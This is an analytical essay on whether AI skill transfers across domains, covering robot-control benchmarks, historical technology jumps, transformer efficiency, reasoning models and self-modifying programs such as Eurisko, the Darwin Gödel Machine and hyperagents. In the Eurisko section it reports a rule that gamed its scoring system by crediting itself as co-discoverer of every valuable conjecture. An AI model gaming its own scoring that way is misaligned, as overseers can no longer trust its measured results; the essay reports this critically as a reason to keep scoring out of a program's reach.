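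The survey emphasises how far scores drop from each version to the next. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second. According to the survey, a model that had learned to find rules in general should not do so much worse on harder puzzles of the same kind. But the second version is harder for people too. Panels of experts can solve all of it, while an individual scores about 60% on average, so by February 2026 the leading models were ahead of a typical person.

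The winners of a 2025 contest that strictly limited computing power scored 24% on the second version of the test after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. The test was meant to make such deliberate training on the domain useless. A network with only 7 million parameters, which nobody would call a general intelligence, scored 45% on the first version, so a very narrow system can do well on these puzzles.

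### A language model at the controls of a robot

The most striking recent case of apparent transfer is in robotics. In 2022 a language model could plan a robot's chores, such as working out that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag, but other software had to move the arm. In 2023 Google trained a model to move the arm itself, using 130,000 demonstrations of robots at work. In tests earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that general language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained for the purpose.

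OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and promoted its skill at operating computers, including 3D design software. People then tried it on robots. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it was briefly the top model on RoboDojo, a robot-control test, ahead of models built for robots. It could specify exactly where a gripper should go, but it had to stop for seconds at a time to reason and was far too large to run on the robot.

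Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an index of robot control in which general language models held the first two places by November. By then, the company's measure of the best system's ability had risen more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. During that previous year, the company had found no measurable progress on tasks that need precision.

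Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader test in simulation. Each model controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

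Even within household work, skill at one task was a poor predictor of skill at another. Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. Every model could walk to a goal every time. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry in the washing machine.

This is close to what Armstrong meant by a gain of function, since models known for writing and programming became able to do manual work. It may also be real transfer, because somebody who can design a gearbox on a screen already knows a lot about how objects fit together. But testing a finished model can't show what it was trained on. OpenAI has robotics staff, and if they included robot data in Astra's training, the result is much less surprising. The company could settle this by disclosing what it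 trained Astra on, or by training a smaller model without robot data and testing that.

### Ability without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the picture of AI moving along a line from narrow to human-level to superhuman. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them.

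Suppose one system scores 90 at mathematics and 20 at housework, and another scores 50 at both. If both count equally, the first system leads 55 to 50. If housework counts for 70% of the total, the second leads 50 to 41. Neither weighting is wrong, so which system is more intelligent depends on how much weight someone chooses to give each skill.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman skills with mistakes few people would ever make. An image-recognition program might correctly identify thousands of photographs and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were measured on a single scale, this mistake would place the program far below humans. They instead compare it to an optical illusion, which fools people without making anyone doubt that people are intelligent.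 For the same reason, they deny that an AI's high IQ score is strong evidence of its other abilities, even though the two may go together in people.

The general factor in AI test scores is evidence that skill carries over between domains. A plain average of a model's other scores explains 77% of the variation in how well models do professional work. But this correlation comes from language models, which a few companies build in similar ways. The network with 7 million parameters did well on the ARC puzzles and would score nothing on a law exam. A result on one test therefore supports a conclusion about another ability only if other systems of the same kind have shown that the two go together. Nobody had that evidence for household robots before this autumn.

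Lists of failures also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), called AI's abilities "jagged" and said that leading systems struggled with simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture, working out how objects fit together in space, and correcting their own simple mistakes partway through a long job. Seven months later, spatial reasoning was one of Astra's selling points. This fits the strange-intelligence view, since the earlier weakness was a poor guide to how soon the models would overcome it.

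If ability has no single scale, there may be no moment when an AI becomes general. An improvement could let an AI do fifty new kinds of task without making it any better at laundry. People counting decisive improvements would then disagree about whether to count that one, depending on which tasks they cared about.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is best suited to checkable tasks. If the skills it produces spread freely, work such as planning a hospital or editing a novel should improve about as fast as mathematics, and the gap should not grow. A growing gap suggests that much of the recent progress comes from deliberate training in each domain. It doesn't rule out transfer, which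 may be weaker than direct practice. For example, if each round of training adds ten points to checkable tasks and three to open-ended ones, the gap widens by seven points per round even though the model improves at both.

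## How large single advances have been

The training method that lets an AI practise on one checkable domain after another was a single advance, and it may have been a large one, even though the practice looks like progress by many steps. We can get some idea from history of how often a single advance achieves as much as many smaller ones, but not whether one improvement would make an AI general.

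AI Impacts has been collecting sudden jumps in technology since 2015. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Ten events clearly put some trend more than a century ahead of its earlier rate, and five others were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 seemed to be worth at least ten years, but the trends before them were too short or noisy for anyone to be sure. Six of the ten largest jumps were:

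| Advance | Best before it | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 13 metres tall | 62.5 metres |
| Paris Gun, First World War | shells about 1 mile high | about 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | the fastest liner | about four times as fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about twice the power of TNT | about 4,500 times |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 14 hours | 24 minutes |
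| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | no resistance below about −243°C | below about −183°C |

About a third of the trends had at least one jump worth more than a century of progress, and on average 14% of a trend's total progress came from such jumps. These figures are probably too high for technology as a whole, since people suggested many of the trends because they suspected a jump. Even so, there were more jumps than Grace had expected.

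Jumps were also much more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, which had 4.6 each on average (counting the doubtful ones), than in other measures, which had 0.7. It's easier to push one feature to an extreme if you are willing to sacrifice the others. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and eventually sold it to lay telegraph cables. Generality is more like a product's overall performance than a single feature such as length, so the lower rate is probably the better guide.

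### How a measure can create or hide a jump

Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The record for the fastest crossing therefore reflected sixteen years of improvement in their speed all at once. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equalled 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have flown that far, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years of progress ahead of the ships.

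An AI that lacked only one ability needed for a job could take over the job just as abruptly once it gained that ability. This need not surprise anyone who had been following the AI's progress. Grace thinks someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that intercontinental missiles caused.

How large an advance looks can depend heavily on a small choice about what to measure. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took more than a week to carry a message across. The telegraph was therefore much faster for short messages, but slower for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a clear jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly in the cost of an explosion.

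A measure can also miss an important advance. Penicillin cured syphilis with much less misery than earlier treatments, but it does not seem to have been much more effective among patients who completed their treatment. Grace found no abrupt change in syphilis deaths, which were already falling quickly.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Within a year of the 1987 superconductor, for example, researchers found materials that worked at even higher temperatures. A single advance may therefore matter more for the faster progress it makes possible than for its immediate gain.

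### Go programs with less built into them

Only two of Grace's trends came from AI. The jump in chess ratings equalled about four years of progress at the earlier rate, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes an earlier review by Grace of software for chess, Go, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem, which found that improvements "tend to be incremental" and look fairly smooth over several years.

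In 2017 many people thought that Go had become an exception. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by learning from human games. It used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it played out quick, rough games to see who tended to win. Its designers had also given it some hand-made descriptions of the board.

AlphaGo Zero did without most of this. It had one network, whose only input was the positions of the stones, and it learned entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and overtook the best existing program in each within a day.

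Yudkowsky was struck by how much human knowledge DeepMind could discard from its Go program. The program also went from making random moves to playing far better than humans so quickly that it spent very little time near the human level. If general intelligence were like Go, a simple method might produce similarly rapid progress in everything else.

Hanson saw Go as just another narrow task, and his view leaves room for an occasional large insight. Go has complete rules and a clear winner, and a computer can simulate millions of games, so a program can learn Go entirely through simulation, but nobody can practise running a hospital that way.

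AlphaZero was also less general than it sounds. The broader method was an achievement, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and each copy could play only that game. AI Impacts had not known whether anyone was already working on that measure, but researchers had held contests for general game players since 2005. Those contests gave programs only minutes to study a new game, while AlphaZero had hours and thousands of specialised chips, so the results are hard to compare.

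Those chips are one reason not to credit AlphaGo Zero's success to a single idea. It also relied on a search method from 2006 and a network design from 2015. Its contribution was to combine them so well that other parts became unnecessary. That kind of advance is very useful, and perhaps the most encouraging kind for believers in compact generality, but it came after a lot of other work.

### What the transformer contributed

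Before the transformer, many leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier word, and during training it can process all the words in a passage at once.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the effect of this change. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better methods reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

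One study replaced the improvements in a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed. Most of the improvements reduced computing by less than a factor of two. All the changes tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate savings had predicted 21.7. Advances can overlap, so combining their separate savings may overstate the total.

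That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. When the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The table extends this pattern to the computing budgets of 2023. Because the savings multiply, each share is based on how many times that saving halves the computing needed.

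| Source of the saving | Factor | Number of halvings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other advances included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

This is the best evidence so far that one idea can account for most of the progress in a field. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 involves about a million times as much computing as the smallest amount used to fit the pattern. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that few people have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain, and better data and many small advances they missed could explain the difference.

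Even if transformers do have a 352-fold advantage over LSTMs, nobody gained all of it at once. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a factor of 352 equals a little over four years of growth. A transformer trained with a typical amount of computing for 2019 should therefore match an LSTM trained with a typical amount for 2023. The advantage was smaller in 2017, and a researcher with one modest computer might hardly have noticed it. As companies bought more chips each year, they gained more from the same idea, which looked from outside like steady improvement in algorithms.

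*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model:

capability = the smaller of (algorithm quality, computing) × computing

Suppose algorithm quality is 100 and computing is 10, and quality counts only up to the level of computing. Capability is then 10 × 10 = 100, and a better algorithm would make no difference. If computing rises to 100, capability rises to 100 × 100 = 10,000. A great idea can therefore add almost nothing to capability until there is enough computing to use it. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because companies were already scaling up. If computing had been scarce, they might have found better ways to train small models instead.

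The transformer gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano. It seems to have contributed more than all the other ideas combined, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but its benefits arrived gradually, as Christiano might have expected. Its main measured benefit was efficiency, so an LSTM with enough computing power might have become just as broad, but later and at a much higher cost.

### Where the rest of the progress came from

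In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, Byrnes (2026) largely accepts this account and tries to classify the remaining advances. He guesses that other improvements to the learning method have improved efficiency by a factor of about 10 since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. Engineers have also made models run more efficiently on particular chips, but he thinks these gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. A single efficiency figure is a poor measure of other advances, which let models handle much longer texts, gave them better training data, or added abilities such as understanding images.

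He checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, a saving of about 600-fold. Byrnes offers one rough way to explain this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

The individual numbers are guesses, but if they are about right, choosing better text mattered more than improving how the model learned from it. That would fit Hanson's expectation that content would matter more than architecture.

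Byrnes also sees some support for his own side. If researchers gained only another factor of 10 in the eight years after finding the transformer, they must have been fairly close to the best they could do with it from early on. Perhaps the first people to find his simple core of intelligence would also soon be close to the best version, without thousands of person-years of refinement. He says the comparison isn't very strong evidence. One reason for caution is that researchers balanced model size against training text incorrectly until 2022, partly because finding the mistake required a series of very expensive training runs. Byrnes expects experiments with the new kind of AI to be cheap, so similar mistakes might not last as long.

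Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in 2025, saying that efficiency was improving perhaps fourfold every year. He described frequent advances that multiply efficiency by about 1.2, occasional ones that double it, and rare ones that increase it tenfold. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, for example by crediting algorithms for work that only keeps new chips as busy as the old ones. But Amodei has seen far more unpublished work than Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model.

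#### A falling price

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than efficiency has improved in these estimates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of getting a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

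Prices fell fastest, by 75-fold a year, soon after a model first reached a score. Two years later, they were falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra until competitors catch up. A reader added that part of the fall may come from investors covering the companies' losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and attributed a gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Byrnes thinks that most of this gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

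A 13-fold fall in price over a year could come from one huge advance or from 14 smaller ones that each cut the price by a factor of 1.2. The fall also doesn't directly measure how many kinds of task an AI can do. If a given score becomes 13 times cheaper to reach, an AI can do the same task 13 times as often for the same money, but it may not be able to do anything new.

### Uneven progress without a decisive advance

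Advances can differ enormously in size without any one of them being enough. Imagine 100 advances in order of size, with the second half as large as the first, the third a third as large, and so on down to the smallest, which is a hundredth as large. If the largest is worth 1, the total is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.19

| Advances | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| The largest | 19% |
| The ten largest | 56% |
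| The other ninety | 44% |

A team that found only the largest breakthrough in this field would have less than a fifth of what it needed, and one that found the seven largest would have about half. Anyone writing a history of the field would still rightly spend most of it on a handful of breakthroughs.

The largest advance's share of the total also depends on how many small advances we count. It would be 44% on a list of five advances, but only 13% on a list of 1,000. Researchers are more likely to study famous advances than forgotten ones, so their results may make progress look more concentrated than it was. The transformer's 72% is high even for a list of five, which suggests it really was unusual.

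An advance can account for a large share of progress and still not be enough on its own. Although the transformer saved computing, it could not have produced today's models without a great deal of computing and text.

### Models that reason at length

Training models to reason at length before answering is the best recent candidate for a single large advance. OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year for models without this training and by 14 points a year for reasoning models.

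We can estimate the immediate gain from reasoning by comparing versions of the same model. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and R1, its reasoning version, scored 139.7 less than a month later. In July 2025, the reasoning version of one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored 5.7 points more than the ordinary version. So the initial jump was about six points, or roughly one year of progress at the old rate, far below the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

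The faster trend has mattered more than the initial jump. Gaining 14 points a year instead of 6 adds 16 points over two years, well over twice the size of the jump. Grace found the same pattern of a jump followed by faster progress in older technologies.

It is harder to say whether the faster progress came from one idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that companies began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written reasoning at about the same time. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined, but these mostly covered mathematics and programming. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which used unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, although there was little earlier data for comparison. So the advance may have had broad uses without improving everything equally.

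Even the date of the change is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. In November 2026, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the date also differed between companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The same advance could have reached the two companies at different times. If so, someone who followed only the best model in the world might see two separate accelerations, even though each company had only one.

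The index may now be rising faster again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Fable 5 had scored 162.5 five months before. At 14 points a year, a gain of 11.5 points would take about ten months, so Fable 5.2 arrived about five months early. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is "just one data point".

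A ten-year standard may be too demanding for a field that moves this fast. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, almost three times the gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2. A model only two years ahead could matter a great deal. Like Armstrong's chess score, the index could also miss a sudden gain in breadth.

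## Programs that modify themselves

People found the transformer and the other large advances in AI, but a program that could improve itself might find the next ones on its own. The 2014 commenter hoped that such a program might become general if somebody gave it the goal of understanding everything. Programs have been rewriting parts of themselves since around 1980, so there is some evidence on whether self-modification makes them more general.

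### Eurisko's rules of thumb

The best-known early self-modifying program is Eurisko, which Doug Lenat built at Stanford. It grew out of AM, his 1976 program for exploring elementary mathematics, which used rules of thumb to decide what to try next. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines much closer, but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

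The program AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and invented new concepts by changing the code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in a test for sets of sets gave a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. This worked because short Lisp expressions often describe useful mathematics. But as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes to them produced useful concepts less often. AM also needed new rules of thumb for its new subjects and could not invent any good ones.

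Lenat therefore tried to let the rules work on each other. Lenat and Brown admitted in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that this was much harder than expected. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), each rule had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them more than a page long, and changing such large blocks of code nearly always gave useless results. Over six years he split the rules into many small, labelled pieces, and the average length of a piece fell from 60 lines to three. After that, changing a piece often produced a rule that made sense.

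For example, one of Eurisko's rules was to generalise anything that had often worked. Eurisko applied this to another successful rule, which required several conditions to hold at once, and loosened it so that any one condition was enough. The loosened rule seemed relevant more often but never was. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions. That rule became permanent after a trial period.

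#### Where Eurisko worked

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could include up to 100 different ships. Most players entered about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. After 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five, but after four more exchanges the opponent had none left.

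Eurisko's fleet won the American tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. One rule of thumb from the first year, to choose values just short of the most extreme the game allowed, helped in the second.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%. He had described the game to the program by hand, in 146 new concepts, and he checked its work after about every 12 hours of running, removing bad rules and rewarding good ones. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew.

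Eurisko's results elsewhere were mixed. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports some novel designs for three-dimensional chips, though only about one candidate in 500 was interesting. In mathematics, Eurisko found 11 valuable new rules in 500 hours of running, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. It never played Go well. In a simulation of evolution, it learned which changes to an animal tended to succeed together, and the animals then improved much faster than they had with random changes.

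Lenat applied Eurisko to eight domains, so its method was much broader than a chess program's. But someone had to describe each domain and supply a way to try ideas out, such as a battle simulator. Self-modification then improved Eurisko's performance within that domain but did not extend the program to new ones, which is closer to a gain of aptitude than to a gain of function.

#### Why Eurisko stalled

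Eurisko could also edit the code that controlled it, which might have let it keep getting better at improving itself. Lenat found that these edits always caused bugs, partly because the program had too little knowledge of programming. The scoring system also failed when one rule soon earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable new conjecture. Lenat eventually had to protect a small part of the code from Eurisko's changes.

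Lenat's explanation of Eurisko's limits changed over the next few years. In 1983 he thought a suitable format for storing its knowledge mattered even more than new rules. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Edward Feigenbaum instead blamed the small amount of knowledge it had started with. They compared Eurisko to a campfire too small and too far from the trees to start a forest fire. They also proposed that intelligence needs no undiscovered method of reasoning, which is almost the opposite of Byrnes's belief in a simple core.

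In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat asked why learning programs don't "just keep on going and become generally intelligent". He answered that even Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows, and that people mostly learn things close to what they already know. This was the reasoning behind his hand-built Cyc project. Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated that a big improvement would need just under a million entries, about two centuries of human labour and $50 million. Lenat expected that by about 1994 it would be cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly on its own.

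Cyc's slow learning counts against that forecast, but a program could need a great deal of knowledge even if typing it in is a poor way to supply it. One could test this by giving a program like Eurisko vastly more knowledge and seeing whether it got better at changing itself. Language models have since made something like this test possible, because they contain a lot of knowledge about programming, which Eurisko lacked, and can usually edit a program without breaking it.

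### From proof to trial and error

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that searches for proofs that changes to its own code would help, and makes a change only after finding such a proof. These proofs are rarely available. A mathematician can prove that one way of sorting a list takes fewer steps than another, but nobody can prove that a new search tool will make a language model better at repairing software. The effect depends on the model's training and on the job, and the tool might make the model worse at it.

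Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system evolves coding agents, each of which is a language model together with the code that tells it how to work. It repeats four steps:

1. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one that can run commands and edit files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive partly at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working descendants. Every agent has some chance.
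3. The parent studies the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature, and edits a copy of its own code to add it.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, beginning with ten and giving more to agents that do well. An agent that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a careful engineer might make. For example, agents learned to open only the relevant lines of a file, or to try a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt.

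Keeping weaker agents was useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. When they used the first agent to make every edit, the early gains soon tapered off. Some of the progress therefore came from agents getting better at improving agents, which is called recursive self-improvement.

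The researchers also tested the best agents under conditions they had not evolved for:

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

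The changes were useful beyond one model and one test, and agents that had evolved on Python also did well in other programming languages. But all of the tasks involved programming, so the results don't show that the gains could extend to another domain.

Self-modification will probably work less well outside programming. An agent edits itself by writing code, and the tests also measure how well it writes code, so whatever helps it pass the tests is likely to help with its next edit. If the tests measured poetry, the selected agents would write better poems but might be no better at rewriting their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on a separate procedure to decide what each agent should change. People wrote that procedure with programming in mind, and the agents could not edit it.

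### Editing the editor

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised November 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The solving part does the task, and the improving part edits the program. Because the improving part belongs to the program, it can edit itself too.

The first hyperagent was very simple. Its solving part sent each task to a language model and returned the answer. Its improving part received the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left, and could change anything in the code. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the original system had, although nobody had designed them for programming.

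Zhang and colleagues then ran the system on two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the scoring rule that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn by trial and error. The agents practised on making the robot walk, and the final test was to get its body as high off the ground as possible.

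| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted to each task by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improving part | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The evolved scores are medians of five runs, each lasting 100 rounds. The hyperagents' lead over the system that people had adapted was small enough to be chance, but the hyperagents didn't need people to adapt them. Their scoring rules nearly always taught the robot to jump, while the adapted system's rules often taught it only to stand tall.

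The improving part had also begun to record each version's scores, check whether recent versions were better than older ones, and keep written notes. In one note, it wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should be to combine them. These records are a modest form of the lasting memory that language models lack. The weights stayed the same, but later versions could learn from earlier mistakes.

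#### Moving to olympiad mathematics

None of these habits is specific to papers or robots, so the part that makes improvements might be useful elsewhere. To test this, Zhang and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a third task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent received a problem, a student-style solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and had to match a human expert's grade.

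The researchers moved the two parts together and separately. They allowed 50 rounds of changes to the solving part and kept the improving part fixed. The table gives the median gain in accuracy over five runs, with the range that probably contains the true median.

| Evolved parts moved to grading | Gain after 50 rounds | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Solving part only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
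| Improving part only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improving part. The evolved agents also scored 0.0 on grading at first, but they were better at improving from there. The solving part sometimes helped, since its range reaches 0.560, but it was unreliable. Agents from the system that people had adapted by hand gained nothing on the new task, so success at reviewing papers and training robots was not enough by itself.

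In this case, a gain in one domain helped in another. This fits the idea of an ensemble that can build new abilities. It also partly fits compact generality, because a few simple habits helped with three different tasks.

#### A head start

The starting score of zero makes the gain look larger than it was. The first agent scored 0.0 at grading because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and the same thing happened in paper review. The language model may already have graded fairly well, but in a format the test could not read. If it would have scored 0.5 with the format corrected, then 0.5 of the 0.630 came from fixing the format and only 0.13 from better grading. A fairer comparison would start with an agent that already used the right format. Even so, the original improving part usually failed to solve the problem in 50 rounds and the evolved one succeeded, so evolution had made it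 more effective.

The language model was also frozen and already general. It could read a proof, write Python and follow grading guidelines before the experiment began. The hyperagent found a better way to use these abilities, but it did not turn a narrow system into a general one. If it had used a chess program instead of a language model, the hyperagent could not have read the problems or edited its own code.

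In a longer experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the improving part keep changing for 200 rounds. Hyperagents that had already evolved on papers and robots reached 0.640 on grading, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group nearly caught up presumably because it developed useful editing methods of its own. If the earlier experience had raised the limit of what the system could achieve, the first group should have finished clearly ahead, so the evidence supports only a head start.

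The two groups may still differ slightly in the highest score they can reach. The likely ranges were 0.550 to 0.720 for the experienced hyperagents and 0.510 to 0.680 for the beginners, so five runs of each could easily have missed a small difference. But the earlier gap between 0.630 and 0.0 had almost disappeared. Someone who stopped the experiment after 50 rounds might have thought that one transferable skill determined whether the hyperagents succeeded, when it mostly saved them time.

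The best grader came from combining the evolved improving part with a hand-built solving part. The hand-built grader alone scored 0.670 on the test, and 200 rounds of changes raised this to 0.700. On the full set of problems, its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. These gains are useful but much smaller than the jump from zero.

The hyperagents also could not change the tasks, how the system scored them or, in the main experiments, how it chose parents. Eurisko's self-crediting rule shows why researchers might want to keep scoring out of a program's reach, but people then still have to supply a test for each new domain. They could do so for grading because experts had already marked the solutions. Scoring plans for a hospital would be much harder. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

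### Systems that change their own weights

The language models in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents stayed frozen, so these systems could store what they learned only in code and notes. A system that changed its own weights could also change the model's knowledge and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues imagined agents that would rewrite their own training code and train new models, but left this for later because it would take so much computing.

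Changing a system's weights does not by itself make it broader. AlphaZero's weights changed throughout its training while its learning method stayed the same, and each copy still played only one game.

In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) develops three ways for language models to depend less on people. The first helps a model learn from a small collection of documents. Models usually need to see a fact in many forms before they absorb it, so the method turns the documents into a larger, more varied set of texts and trains the model on those. In the second, a model writes extra training text for itself from a fixed amount of human text, without copying from a more capable model. The third uses AI to search for better training methods.

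A model that trained itself on a few documents, such as beekeeping manuals, would know more about bees, but it might need just as many manuals to learn about bridges. The gain would cross domains, as the hyperagents' did, only if learning about bees made it easier to learn about bridges. Writing extra text for the first stage of training could have wider effects, because that stage supports nearly everything a language model does. However, better scores on many subjects would not prove that learning one subject had helped the model learn another.

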